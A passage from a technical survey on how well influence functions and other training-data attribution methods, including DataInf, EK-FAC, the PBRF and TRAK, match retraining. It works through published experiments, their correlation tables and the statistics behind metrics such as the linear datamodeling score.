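| Arithmetic without reasoning, Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.770, 0.258 | 1.000, 0.999 | 0.10 |
| Arithmetic with reasoning, Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.772, 0.258 | 1.000, 0.996 | 0.10 |
| Drawing styles, Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.692, 0.533 | 0.820, 0.687 | 0.33 |
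| Individual subjects, Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.820, 0.210 | 0.865, 0.315 | 0.03 |

DataInf did better than gradient similarity in every row, and by a very large margin on arithmetic. The arithmetic gap could arise because DataInf suppresses directions that the gradients share. If the gradients of all the arithmetic problems have a large component in common, gradient similarity may rank the same few examples highest for every query, whereas DataInf would remove much of that component.

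However, the classes were easy to recognize from the text. Each arithmetic class used one template with different numbers. Each sentence-transformation class had its own chatbot name in the prompts, and the prompts for each individual subject included a unique random string, as in "a 5a2PZ dog". A simple text search might also have found the right class, but Kwon and colleagues did not include one. A high score also doesn't require the model to have learned the task. On the arithmetic problems without reasoning, the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat answered only 20% correctly, yet DataInf's recall was 0.999.

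The 0.64 on RoBERTa-large and the figures near 1.0 in the easiest rows measure different things, so the higher figures don't show a better approximation. The 0.64 measures agreement with a numerical formula across all training examples, whereas a recall of 0.999 requires only that one class ranks above nine others. A method could rank all 90 examples of the right class first and still order those 90 at random.

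The experiments on larger models differed from the RoBERTa-large test in more than the reference value. The query on RoBERTa-large was the average loss over a validation set, while each test example was a separate query on the larger models. The LoRA matrices in the Llama experiments were also ten times as large as the largest on RoBERTa-large, which raises the error bound a hundredfold, other things being equal. The correlations had already been falling between ranks 1 and 4. This is less of a concern for Stable Diffusion, where Kwon and colleagues used ranks 1 and 4. A later test applied DataInf to language models with 7 billion parameters, again without exact influence as the reference.

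### Does a closer match to the formula predict retraining better?

The correlation of 0.64 is with exact influence, not with retraining, and correlations can't simply be chained. If DataInf has a correlation $a$ with exact influence, and exact influence has a correlation $b$ with retraining, the correlation between DataInf and retraining can lie anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

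With $a = 0.64$ and an assumed $b$ of 0.5, the range runs from −0.35 to 0.99. Raising $a$ to 0.9 narrows it to between 0.07 and 0.83. Arithmetic alone therefore can't show that a closer approximation is a better predictor, and an experiment is needed.

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested Hessian approximations on MLPs with fewer than 10,000 parameters, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. They started from the full Hessian and reduced the computation in four steps: replacing it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, ignoring interactions between layers, approximating each layer with EK-FAC, and dropping the eigenvalue correction to get K-FAC. At each step they measured the error of the inverse and the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The LDS required about 5,000 retrained models per setting, with 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data.

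Overall, more accurate inverses predicted retraining better. The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton Hessian had the highest LDS, followed by the version without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. But the amount of error a step added was a poor predictor of how much it lowered the LDS. The table gives each step's share of the total error added between the Hessian and K-FAC, followed by its share of the total LDS lost, for a network with eight layers of 16 units.

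| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4%, 72% | 3%, 19% | 0%, 5% |
| Ignoring interactions between layers | 7%, 13% | 13%, 26% | 8%, 47% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | 30%, −2% | 27%, 30% | 51%, 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60%, 18% | 58%, 24% | 41%, 39% |

After 10 epochs, the step that added the least error lowered the LDS the most, while moving to EK-FAC added 30% of the error but raised the LDS slightly. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimates are less precise for networks this early in training, so the exact shares of error may be somewhat off.

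These results matter for RoBERTa-large because the matrix that Kwon and colleagues call exact already ignores interactions between layers and uses gradients in place of second derivatives. The first two rows of the table, which come closest to those simplifications, account for 46% to 85% of the lost LDS. A method could therefore match Kwon and colleagues' exact influence and still lose LDS because of these simplifications. The size of that loss on RoBERTa-large is unknown. Hong and colleagues did not test DataInf, LoRA or any transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, and they say that their ordering of methods may not hold for larger models.

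Wang and colleagues found the same general pattern on somewhat larger networks. Their method, ASTRA, refines the EK-FAC answer with a few hundred steps of a LiSSA-like update, bringing it closer to the true damped Gauss-Newton inverse. This raised the LDS in almost all of their settings, including MLPs, a small image network called ResNet-9, and GPT-2, an early language model whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters. For GPT-2, they fine-tuned 1,000 models to get the reference values.

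The largest gain was on ResNet-9, where the LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA. The 0.6 also used scores averaged over several trained models, so the better inverse explains only part of the gain. Across many settings, ASTRA reached about 0.5 with one model and often 0.6 with averaging. Wang and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle is the inverse in some settings and, in others, an assumption such as the single optimum, which a better inverse can't fix.

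Sindlinger and colleagues found a less regular pattern on models similar to GPT-2 that they trained from scratch, using labelled sentences as the reference. Gradient similarity was the weakest method and K-FAC was the best at finding sentences with the relevant grammar. But TrackStar was best for facts, even though it builds its matrix from the gradients of the recorded labels and so should approximate the curvature less accurately than K-FAC. The eigenvalue correction that separates EK-FAC from K-FAC brought no clear improvement, although it had clearly helped on Hong and colleagues' small MLPs.

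## Checking against retraining without one example: MLPs and CNNs

Leave-one-out retraining, the most direct test of an influence score, has given very different results on small image networks. Koh and Liang found a Pearson correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a small CNN, while Bae and colleagues found 0.03 for an MLP. The experiments used different networks, removed different kinds of examples and retrained for different lengths of time, which probably explains much of the difference.

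### Choices behind a single correlation

Studies differ in how they choose which examples to remove. Koh and Liang removed the training images with the largest scores in absolute value, and Basu and colleagues also removed mostly high-scoring images, while Bae and colleagues chose examples at random.

Removing high-scoring images makes a high correlation easier to get. Suppose the scores match the true effects perfectly, but each retraining adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the measured change. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation will be about 0.89. Among ordinary examples, whose effects might have a standard deviation of only 0.1, it will be about 0.20. Selecting by absolute value also mixes strongly helpful examples with strongly harmful ones, so a method that gets only the signs right will still get a high correlation. The test is still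 relevant for users who look only at the top-ranked examples.

The choice of query has a similar effect. When the model does badly on a query, the gradient of the query loss is usually large, so removing a training example has a larger effect relative to the noise. Koh and Liang used a misclassified test image, and Basu and colleagues often used the test example with the highest loss. A language model's own output is a less favourable query, because the model usually gives such text a fairly high probability and therefore a low loss.

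A warm start, which continues from the finished weights, costs less than a cold start and stays closer to the weights at which the formula takes its derivatives. However, its length matters. Removing $z$ takes a gradient of size $g/N$ out of every training step. Along a direction with no curvature, plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore moves the weights by $\eta T g/N$ after $T$ steps. The damped influence formula predicts $g/(N\lambda)$ along the same direction. The two agree when

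$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\eta T}$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, 10,000 steps correspond to a damping of 0.01, and 5,000 steps to 0.02. Someone who retrains for longer without changing the damping is comparing the scores with a different quantity from the one they estimate.

Finally, a correlation based on few removals is imprecise. With 20 removed examples, its absolute value must exceed about 0.44 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. The threshold is about 0.31 with 40 examples and about 0.20 with 100.

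### High correlations on the first small networks

Koh and Liang began with a logistic regression that recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST. It had 7,840 parameters, a penalty on large weights and 55,000 training images. For one misclassified test image, they retrained the model without each of the 500 highest-scoring training images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The scores stayed accurate when they used LiSSA instead of solving the linear system exactly, even though LiSSA sampled only 50,000 images in total.

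They then tested a CNN with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the digits for 500,000 steps. Its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping of 0.01. They removed the 100 highest-scoring images one at a time and retrained from the finished weights for 30,000 steps each time, which gave the correlation of 0.86.

This result is surprisingly good for a model that had not converged (another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12). An appendix to the paper partly explains why. Near a minimum, the influence formula gives roughly the effect of reweighting the example and taking one Newton step, plus a constant that is the same for every example. Adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the Pearson correlation, so unfinished training can make every predicted change wrong without lowering the correlation.

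Koh and Liang also tested a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a kink. The formula needs a second derivative, which doesn't exist at the kink, and the influence scores greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. When they replaced the kink with a smooth curve for the influence calculation only, the scores' correlation with the retraining results was 0.95. Many neural networks contain similar kinks because their units output zero for any negative input.

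The CNN was also a favourable case because it had fewer than half as many parameters as training images, whereas modern networks often have far more parameters than examples. The MLP that Bae and colleagues trained on a tenth of the same digits had about 1.9 million weights, or roughly 300 per image. A network that large can fit its training data in many different ways.

### From Iris to ImageNet

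Basu and colleagues tested progressively larger networks, starting with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, where they could invert the true Hessian and so rule out errors from approximating the inverse. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, then retrained it from the finished weights for 7,500. The query was the test flower with the highest loss, and they compared influence scores with retraining results for the top 16.6% of training examples.

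For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. As the hidden layer widened from 8 to 50 units, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It also fell considerably in deeper networks, such as one with eight layers. LiSSA, which approximates the inverse Hessian, did only slightly worse than the exact inverse, though the difference was larger in deeper networks, so the approximation was not the main cause of these failures.

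With the small CNN from Koh and Liang's paper, they confirmed that high-scoring images are an easier test. Scores agreed well with retraining for the top 100 images, but much less well for 100 images near the 30th percentile. Part of this drop may come from the narrower spread of effects in the second group. Even for the top images, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the query.

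For larger networks, they removed the top 40 images for each of two queries, the test images with the highest and the median loss. They again retrained from the finished weights, for 6% of the original number of steps. Each cell in the table gives the Pearson and then the Spearman correlation, for networks trained with weight decay. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the networks listed below LeNet are deeper CNNs.

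| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.95, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83, 0.51 | 0.28, 0.29 | 0.81, 0.69 | 0.45, 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.34, 0.44 | 0.29, 0.18 | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.66, 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.32, 0.26 | 0.28, 0.22 | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.49, 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49, 0.26 | 0.39, 0.35 | 0.64, 0.42 | 0.25, 0.26 |
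| ResNet-50 | 0.24, 0.22 | 0.29, 0.19 | 0.46, 0.36 | 0.24, 0.09 |

The smallest network has the highest correlations on MNIST, and ResNet-50 has some of the lowest on both datasets. But correlations don't fall steadily with depth. ResNet-18 has a higher Pearson correlation on MNIST than the shallower VGG networks, and most of the deep networks have higher correlations on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, than on MNIST. Basu and colleagues suggest that this is because a network of a given depth has less spare capacity on CIFAR-10. Each correlation is based on 40 images, so several of the low values are indistinguishable from zero.

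The choice of query can matter as much as the choice of network. For LeNet on MNIST, switching from the test image with the highest loss to the one with the median loss lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.83 to 0.28. Influence estimates may therefore be less reliable when the query is text that the language model generated itself, because such text usually has low loss.

Weight decay doesn't always help. For the highest-loss query on MNIST, training without it lowered the Pearson correlation from 0.95 to 0.41 for the small CNN and from 0.83 to 0.18 for LeNet. But on CIFAR-10, VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18 all had higher correlations without it. Even the small CNN did worse once the weight-decay factor exceeded 0.01.

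Results were poor for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On ImageNet, both correlations were below 0.15 for both test images, which is no better than chance with 50 removed images per query. The scores may be bad at this scale, but the reference values are too noisy to tell, because the loss on a test image also shifts when training continues on all the data.

### Objections to the test

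In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argue that influence functions may appear fragile because of how they are validated. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each setting and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They attribute the decline reported earlier to a lack of statistical testing.

This usefully corrects conclusions drawn from single runs, but the two experiments differ in a way that weakens the comparison. Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the last layer is a logistic regression on their features and its loss is convex, so adding layers below it can't create the many optima that cause trouble in a full network. Basu and colleagues appear to have used all the parameters, so both results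 could be correct.

Epifano and colleagues also found that the agreement disappeared on larger networks. They tested a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten times each. Only the small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation. Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over each weight, gave the most accurate scores on Iris, but this advantage did not carry over to the larger networks.

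They also object to the Spearman correlation. In one of their examples, predicted and true changes agree well on Iris but differ greatly on MNIST, yet the Spearman correlation is about 0.85 in absolute value for both. They are right that a rank correlation hides errors of magnitude. But hiding those errors makes poor predictions look better, so it can't explain why correlations fall in larger networks.

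Their objection to retraining from the finished weights is more serious. On Iris, the test loss changed smoothly during retraining. On MNIST it jumped sharply, which suggests that the network was leaving the minimum where the formula had been applied. The removed example also has much less weight on MNIST, 1/60,000 for the full training set compared with 1/150 for Iris. Its effect may therefore be hundreds of times smaller, which makes it hard to detect when the loss jumps during retraining.

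Basu and colleagues checked their warm-start retraining against retraining from scratch, and report that the two led to similar weights and correlations. Bae and colleagues found large differences between warm-start retraining and retraining from scratch, and suggest that weight decay and training to convergence had reduced such differences in earlier work.

Epifano and colleagues conclude that the flawed tests provide no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. By the same reasoning, those tests can't show that influence functions are accurate on large networks.

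### Five gaps between a score and retraining

Bae and colleagues moved from retraining to the influence score in five steps and measured the difference each step makes.

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original initialization and retraining from the finished weights.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished weights.
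- The non-convergence gap arises because an unfinished model keeps improving during retraining, whichever example is missing.
- The linearization error comes from replacing the model's true response with a straight line.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse Hessian only approximately, for instance with too few steps of LiSSA.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how a warm start can hide the effect of removing a training example. Both weights start at 0. One training example requires $a + b = 2$ and another requires $a = 2$, so the trained model has $a = 2$ and $b = 0$. If the second example is removed, retraining from these weights (a warm start) changes nothing, because the model already fits the remaining example perfectly. Retraining from (0, 0) instead takes gradient descent to the nearest solution, $a = b = 1$. The removed example has an influence score of zero,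 because the model fits it exactly and its gradient is therefore zero. The score matches the result of the warm start but not the change produced by retraining from scratch.

The other four gaps appear when we fit a mean to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. Suppose training stopped early, at $\theta = 2.5$ instead of 3, and the damping is 1. The table shows the $\theta$ each procedure gives when we remove the 6.

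| Procedure | Resulting $\theta$ | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 2.00 | |
| Retraining from 2.5 | 2.00 | 0 (warm start) |
| Adding the penalty for moving away from 2.5 | 2.29 | 0.29 (proximity) |
| Also holding predictions at their present values (PBRF) | 2.00 | 0.29 (non-convergence) |
| Replacing the response with a straight line | 2.06 | 0.06 (linearization) |
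| Solving with ten LiSSA steps of size 0.1, starting from no change | 2.11 | 0.05 (solver) |

The differences add up to about 0.7, but the final estimate is only 0.11 from the retraining result because the errors partly cancel. The sum of the differences is an upper limit on the total error, so a good match with retraining doesn't prove that each difference is small.

### The PBRF objective, term by term

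The fourth row of the table gives the PBRF. If $\theta^s$ denotes the weights at which training stopped, the PBRF is the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{N} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

where $f(\theta, x_i)$ is the network's output for training input $x_i$.

The first term holds the model's predictions near their present values. For an output $y$, a present output $y^s$ and a training label $t_i$, the Bregman divergence is

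$$D_i(y, y^s) = L(y, t_i) - L(y^s, t_i) - \nabla_y L(y^s, t_i)^\top (y - y^s)$$

This term is the loss minus its tangent line at the present output $y^s$. With the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(y - t_i)^2$, it simplifies to $\frac{1}{2}(y - y^s)^2$, which doesn't depend on the label. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, minimizing this term amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the labels. The present weights are then already optimal before any example is downweighted.

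The second term represents the deletion by raising the loss on the removed example. The third term keeps the weights close to $\theta^s$ and uses the same $\lambda$ as the damping in the influence formula.

### Correlations with retraining and with the PBRF

For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples one at a time. They trained the original network, then ran the warm start and the PBRF optimization for half as many additional epochs. The cold start repeated the whole schedule with the same initialization and, at first, the same data order. The table gives Pearson and then Spearman correlations with the influence scores for CNNs trained on a tenth of MNIST.

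| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.93, 0.52 | 0.32, 0.25 | −0.19, 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.58 | −0.16, −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98, 0.77 | −0.28, −0.51 | 0.45, −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.02, 0.09 | 0.09, −0.06 |

Pearson correlations with the PBRF are high in every case, while correlations with retraining scatter around zero. The individual retraining figures are not very reliable. For the MLP on MNIST, the paper gives a cold-start correlation of −0.55 in one place and −0.10 in another, for what appears to be the same setting, though a difference this large is unsurprising with 20 examples. On logistic regression, the published version of the paper reports a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with retraining, so the basic procedure works when the loss has a single optimum.

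The results are more consistent for the sizes of the gaps, which Bae and colleagues measured as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training set. For ResNet-20 on MNIST, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were 4.4, 4.1 and 4.9, while the linearization and solver errors were only 0.001 and 0.002. The small linearization error challenges Basu and colleagues' explanation that the straight-line approximation causes the decline with depth. They measured the approximation's error as the whole difference between the predicted and retrained parameters, to which damping and unfinished training can also contribute.

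A variation on retraining supports the new account without using the PBRF. Bae and colleagues continued training from the finished weights in two separate runs, one with all the data and one without the chosen example. They added the difference between the two sets of weights to the original weights and measured the test loss with the resulting weights. For MLPs, replacing the ordinary warm start with this method raised the Pearson correlation with the influence scores from 0.24 to 0.52 and from 0.44 to 0.92 on two small regression datasets, from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST, and from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST (images of clothing).

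The correlation presumably rose because the test loss was measured near the original weights, where the influence formula takes its gradient. In the ordinary warm start, the extra training moves the model to weights where the query's gradient may point in a different direction. Subtracting the same number from every measured change in loss could not have raised the correlation.

The only transformer in the study was a two-layer language model with 256 hidden dimensions, trained for ten epochs on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. Its gaps were 57.9 for the warm start, 30.8 for proximity, 61.7 for non-convergence, 5.0 for linearization and 3.3 for the solver. Linearization and the solver together make up about 5% of the total, compared with less than 1% for every other neural network in the study.

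Even this small share doesn't show that the scores match the PBRF. Removing one example may barely change the PBRF, so an error that is small compared with the effect of extra training could still be large compared with the effect of removing the example. A correlation would show how well the scores match, as it does for the CNNs, but the paper reports none for the transformer. Grosse and colleagues later measured agreement with the PBRF on larger language models.

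### A well-defined answer to another question

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are accurate rather than fragile, but that they estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead of the effect of retraining without an example. The CNN results support this, since an independent optimization gives similar scores, which suggests the scores are not noise. Researchers can also use the PBRF to tell whether a new approximation is better than an old one.

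However, the PBRF uses the same starting weights and damping as the influence formula, so comparing the two tests only the linear approximation and the solver. The comparison can't test whether a warm start, a penalty on moving the weights and fixed predictions suit the user's purpose.

A publisher may want to know whether a model would still reproduce a passage if its developer had never used a certain article. Answering that requires a model trained from the beginning without the article. A developer who removes bad data before the next full training run needs the same comparison. For both, the relevant results are the near-zero correlations with a cold start, not the 0.98 correlation with the PBRF.

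Developers have a better reason to rely on the PBRF if they want to know which examples a prediction depends on at the current weights, or if they want candidates to inspect. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of their MNIST training images, then ranked every image by its influence on itself. The top 20% of the PBRF ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence scores also did much better than random inspection. The scores don't have to predict the result of retraining for this use, because a person checks each selected image.

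Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions are of this kind. They also regard the effect of longer training as a nuisance, which arguably makes influence functions more useful than leave-one-out retraining where the non-convergence gap is the largest. This is convincing for non-convergence, because a user who asks about one example doesn't want the effect of extra epochs mixed in. It is less convincing for the warm-start gap. If an early example led training to one solution instead of another, that is a real effect of the data, and the PBRF leaves it out.

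### How long a prediction holds

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) examines five problematic assumptions behind influence functions. It argues that the scores predict the effects of only a limited amount of fine-tuning, because their predictive power fades as training continues. The paper illustrates this with the language model BERT and the ResNet family of image networks.

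A short calculation shows how this can happen. Take two copies of a model and continue training them on the same batches, except that one copy no longer sees $z$. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between their weights after $t$ steps. For gradient descent, as long as the difference is small,

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

Along a direction with positive curvature $h$ and a suitably small learning rate, $\delta$ settles at the gradient divided by $Nh$, as the influence formula predicts. Along a flat direction, it keeps growing at a steady rate. Along a direction with negative curvature, it grows exponentially. If $\eta h = -0.01$, an initial difference grows by a factor of 2.7 in 100 steps and about 21,000 in 1,000 steps. The two copies are soon so far apart that a formula based on their shared starting point is little use for predicting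 either.

The Gauss-Newton Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so influence scores that use it can't represent this growth, even with a more accurate inverse. Real networks may diverge more slowly because the curvature can change during training, but the calculation shows why a prediction can be accurate after a few hundred steps and inaccurate after many thousands.

This is discouraging for pretraining, because a language model may take hundreds of thousands of steps after it sees a given document, and a full retraining run without that document would repeat all of them. Short fine-tuning runs are closer to the conditions under which the predictions hold.

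### What should change with scale

Bae and colleagues varied the width, depth, training time, weight decay, damping and amount of data removed for an MLP trained on a tenth of MNIST. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship between depth and any of the gaps. The table's middle column lists results measured on small networks, and its right-hand column lists inferences about large generative models, which neither paper tested.

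| Gap | Measured on small networks | Inferred for large generative models |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Smaller with more weight decay; larger when more data is removed | Stays large after pretraining from random weights, since many solutions remain possible; whether it grows is unclear |
| Proximity | Larger with more damping | Grows if the damping stays fixed while the number of flat directions increases |
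| Non-convergence | Smaller with longer training; the largest gap in the two-layer transformer | Stays large if pretraining stops while the loss is still falling |
| Linearization | Smaller in wider networks, from 16 to 8,192 units; much larger when more data is removed | Shrinks for one example among billions, but not for large groups of examples |
| Solver | Smaller with more damping; larger in deeper networks on Iris | Grows, because researchers can afford fewer steps or must use a coarser Hessian |

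If these inferences are right, influence estimates for a very large model could agree well with the PBRF, given a good solver, and still agree poorly with retraining. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps are differences between the PBRF and retraining, so a better solver can't close them.

Fine-tuning should narrow two of these gaps. A cold start then begins from the pretrained weights, which are already close to the fine-tuned ones, so the two kinds of retraining should reach more similar solutions. Several passes over a small dataset can also bring the model closer to convergence than a single pass over a huge one. Both effects are plausible for the LoRA models that Kwon and colleagues scored, but Bae and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, so they did not measure the gaps for fine-tuning.

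## Checking against retraining on random subsets

Noise between training runs can hide the effect of removing one example. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) of Park and colleagues reduces this problem by comparing summed influence scores with the outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data. These outputs differ much more than those from leave-one-out retraining, so the LDS is steadier. It is now a standard test for classifiers, small language models and diffusion models. However, it tests whether the scores predict the effect of large random changes to the data, which is not what most people want to learn from a list of influential examples.

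### Why half the data is easier to measure than one example

Suppose the effects of $N$ training examples on a query add up, and vary across examples with standard deviation $s$. Outputs on the query then have a standard deviation of $s$ across models that each lack one example, and about $s\sqrt{N}/2$ across models trained on random halves of the data. For 50,000 examples, the second is 112 times as large. The noise between runs stays roughly the same, and the number of runs needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so each comparison using random halves needs about 12,500 times fewer runs.

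In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues varied the share of the data in each subset. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs dropped sharply for every attribution method when the subsets left out only one example. They suggest that the reference values, rather than the methods, caused the drop.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) make the general version of this argument in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Because initialization and data order are random, each training run draws one model from a distribution, and the dataset determines only that distribution. An attribution method can at best predict how the distribution shifts when the data changes. On this view, a low correlation with leave-one-out results may only mean that the researchers trained too few models to detect such a small shift.

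They also report that common attribution methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well. This is weak evidence for the methods, because removing one example barely changes the distribution, so a method that predicted no change would also come close. Noise and the five gaps between a score and retraining can both lower the correlation, but more runs reduce only the noise.

### The score and a worked example

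Take $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, each containing the same share of it, usually half. Train $R$ models on each subset with different random seeds $\xi_r$, and average their outputs on a query $q$:

$$\bar y_j = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f\big(q, \theta(S_j, \xi_r)\big)$$

If $\tau_i$ is the influence score of training example $i$ for this query, the prediction for subset $j$ is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predictions and averaged outputs:

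$$\mathrm{LDS}(q) = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\Big(\Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}, \; \{\bar y_j\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

Papers then average it over many queries. For classifiers, Park and colleagues use the output $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This output rises as the model improves, so a positive score still marks a helpful example. They chose it because a sum of one number per training example approximates it well. If no such sum approximates the chosen output well, every method that adds up scores will get a low LDS.

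Suppose four training examples have the scores 3, 1, −1 and −2, and a researcher retrains on four of the six possible pairs.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Retrained output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 4 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 1 |
| {2, 4} | −1 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| {3, 4} | −3 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

Two ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 2, and

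$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4(4^2 - 1)} = 0.8$$

The predictions span 7 units and the outputs only 2, but the LDS uses ranks, so this mismatch in size costs nothing.

### Training noise puts a ceiling on the LDS

Even perfect scores can't predict differences that come from the random seed. If the choice of subset contributes a variance $V_d$ to the output and the seed contributes $V_s$, averaging $R$ runs leaves a noise variance of $V_s/R$. A perfect predictor of the data's effect then has a Pearson correlation with the averaged outputs of

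$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{V_d}{V_d + V_s/R}}$$

If $V_d = 1$ and $V_s = 3$, the ceiling is 0.5 with one run per subset, about 0.79 with five, 0.93 with 20, and 0.99 with 100. If the effects and the noise follow normal distributions, the ceiling for a rank correlation is slightly lower, about 0.48 with one run and 0.78 with five.

An LDS therefore means little without the number of runs used to compute it. If the ceiling is 0.79, a score of 0.27 is about a third of the attainable score. The spread among models trained on the same subset gives an estimate of $V_s$, so a paper with retraining results could also report its ceiling.

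The ceiling also makes it hard to compare networks of different sizes. Bae and colleagues used 100 runs per subset for small regression networks, 20 for the image classifier ResNet-9, and only five for the language models BERT and GPT-2. They used as many as their computing resources allowed, because more runs raised the LDS of TRAK, influence functions and their own method. A lower LDS on a larger model may therefore be partly due to fewer retraining runs. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the highest LDS on ImageNet was only about 0.21, which Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry attribute to both the randomness of training and the limits of current attribution methods.

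Averaging over seeds also discards information. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the LDS tests only whether a method predicts changes in the average output. In a small regression problem, they found one training point whose removal moved the average prediction most and a different point whose removal made the predictions vary far more from run to run. Finding the second kind of point does not improve a method's LDS, though it might matter more to someone investigating why a model sometimes produces a dangerous answer. They suggest replacing the difference in averages with a difference in variance or a distance between the two distributions, but they tested this only on small problems, the largest of which was an MLP trained on MNIST.

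### TRAK and the low scores of influence functions

TRAK treats the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are gradients. For each training example, it computes the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the weights and multiplies it by a random matrix, which compresses it to a vector $\phi_i$ of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Random projection of this kind roughly preserves dot products. The score of example $i$ for a query with compressed gradient $\phi_q$ is

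$$\tau_i = \phi_q^\top \Big(\sum_j \phi_j \phi_j^\top\Big)^{-1} \phi_i \,(1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's correct label. An example that the model already fits confidently gets a score near zero.

Park and colleagues note that one can also derive this formula as an influence function with a Gauss-Newton Hessian. TRAK then averages over several models, each trained on a random half of the data, and sets scores below a threshold to zero. Park and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest LDS on a set of trained models, which tunes TRAK to the measure they use to judge it.

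The table gives the LDS on four tasks. The numbers in brackets show how many trained models were used to compute each set of scores. CIFAR-2 is a two-class version of CIFAR-10. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. TracIn adds up gradient similarity over several checkpoints saved during training. Datamodels estimate the scores by retraining on random subsets.

| Task and model | TRAK | Influence functions | TracIn | Datamodels |
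|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, ResNet-9 | 0.203 (5) | not reported | 0.056 (100) | 0.162 (1,000) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.271 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.056 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI, BERT-base | 0.416 (10) | 0.114 (1) | 0.077 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.188 (100) | 0.037 (20) | 0.008 (1) | 0.145 (30,000) |

TRAK does best in every row, although datamodels can overtake it with more retraining. The language model has the highest correlation, so the correlations do not simply fall with size or difficulty. Influence functions seem to do very badly. A correlation of 0.037 means that their scores predict almost nothing about models trained on half the data.

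Part of that failure may come from the implementation. Park and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer, using 5,000 steps of LiSSA, because the calculation diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. The last-layer calculation was so slow that they scored only 50 to 100 queries, compared with 2,000 for the main evaluation. A low score for the last layer alone doesn't show that influence functions fail on image classifiers in general.

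The LDS can also depend on how many models are averaged. Bae and colleagues found that on FashionMNIST, TRAK's LDS was 0.08 with one model and 0.26 with ten, while TracIn's stayed at about 0.2. Someone with a single large language model can't train nine more, so a score reported for an average of ten models overstates what they can expect. Park and colleagues found that checkpoints saved at different epochs of the same run can partly replace separate models. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate models.

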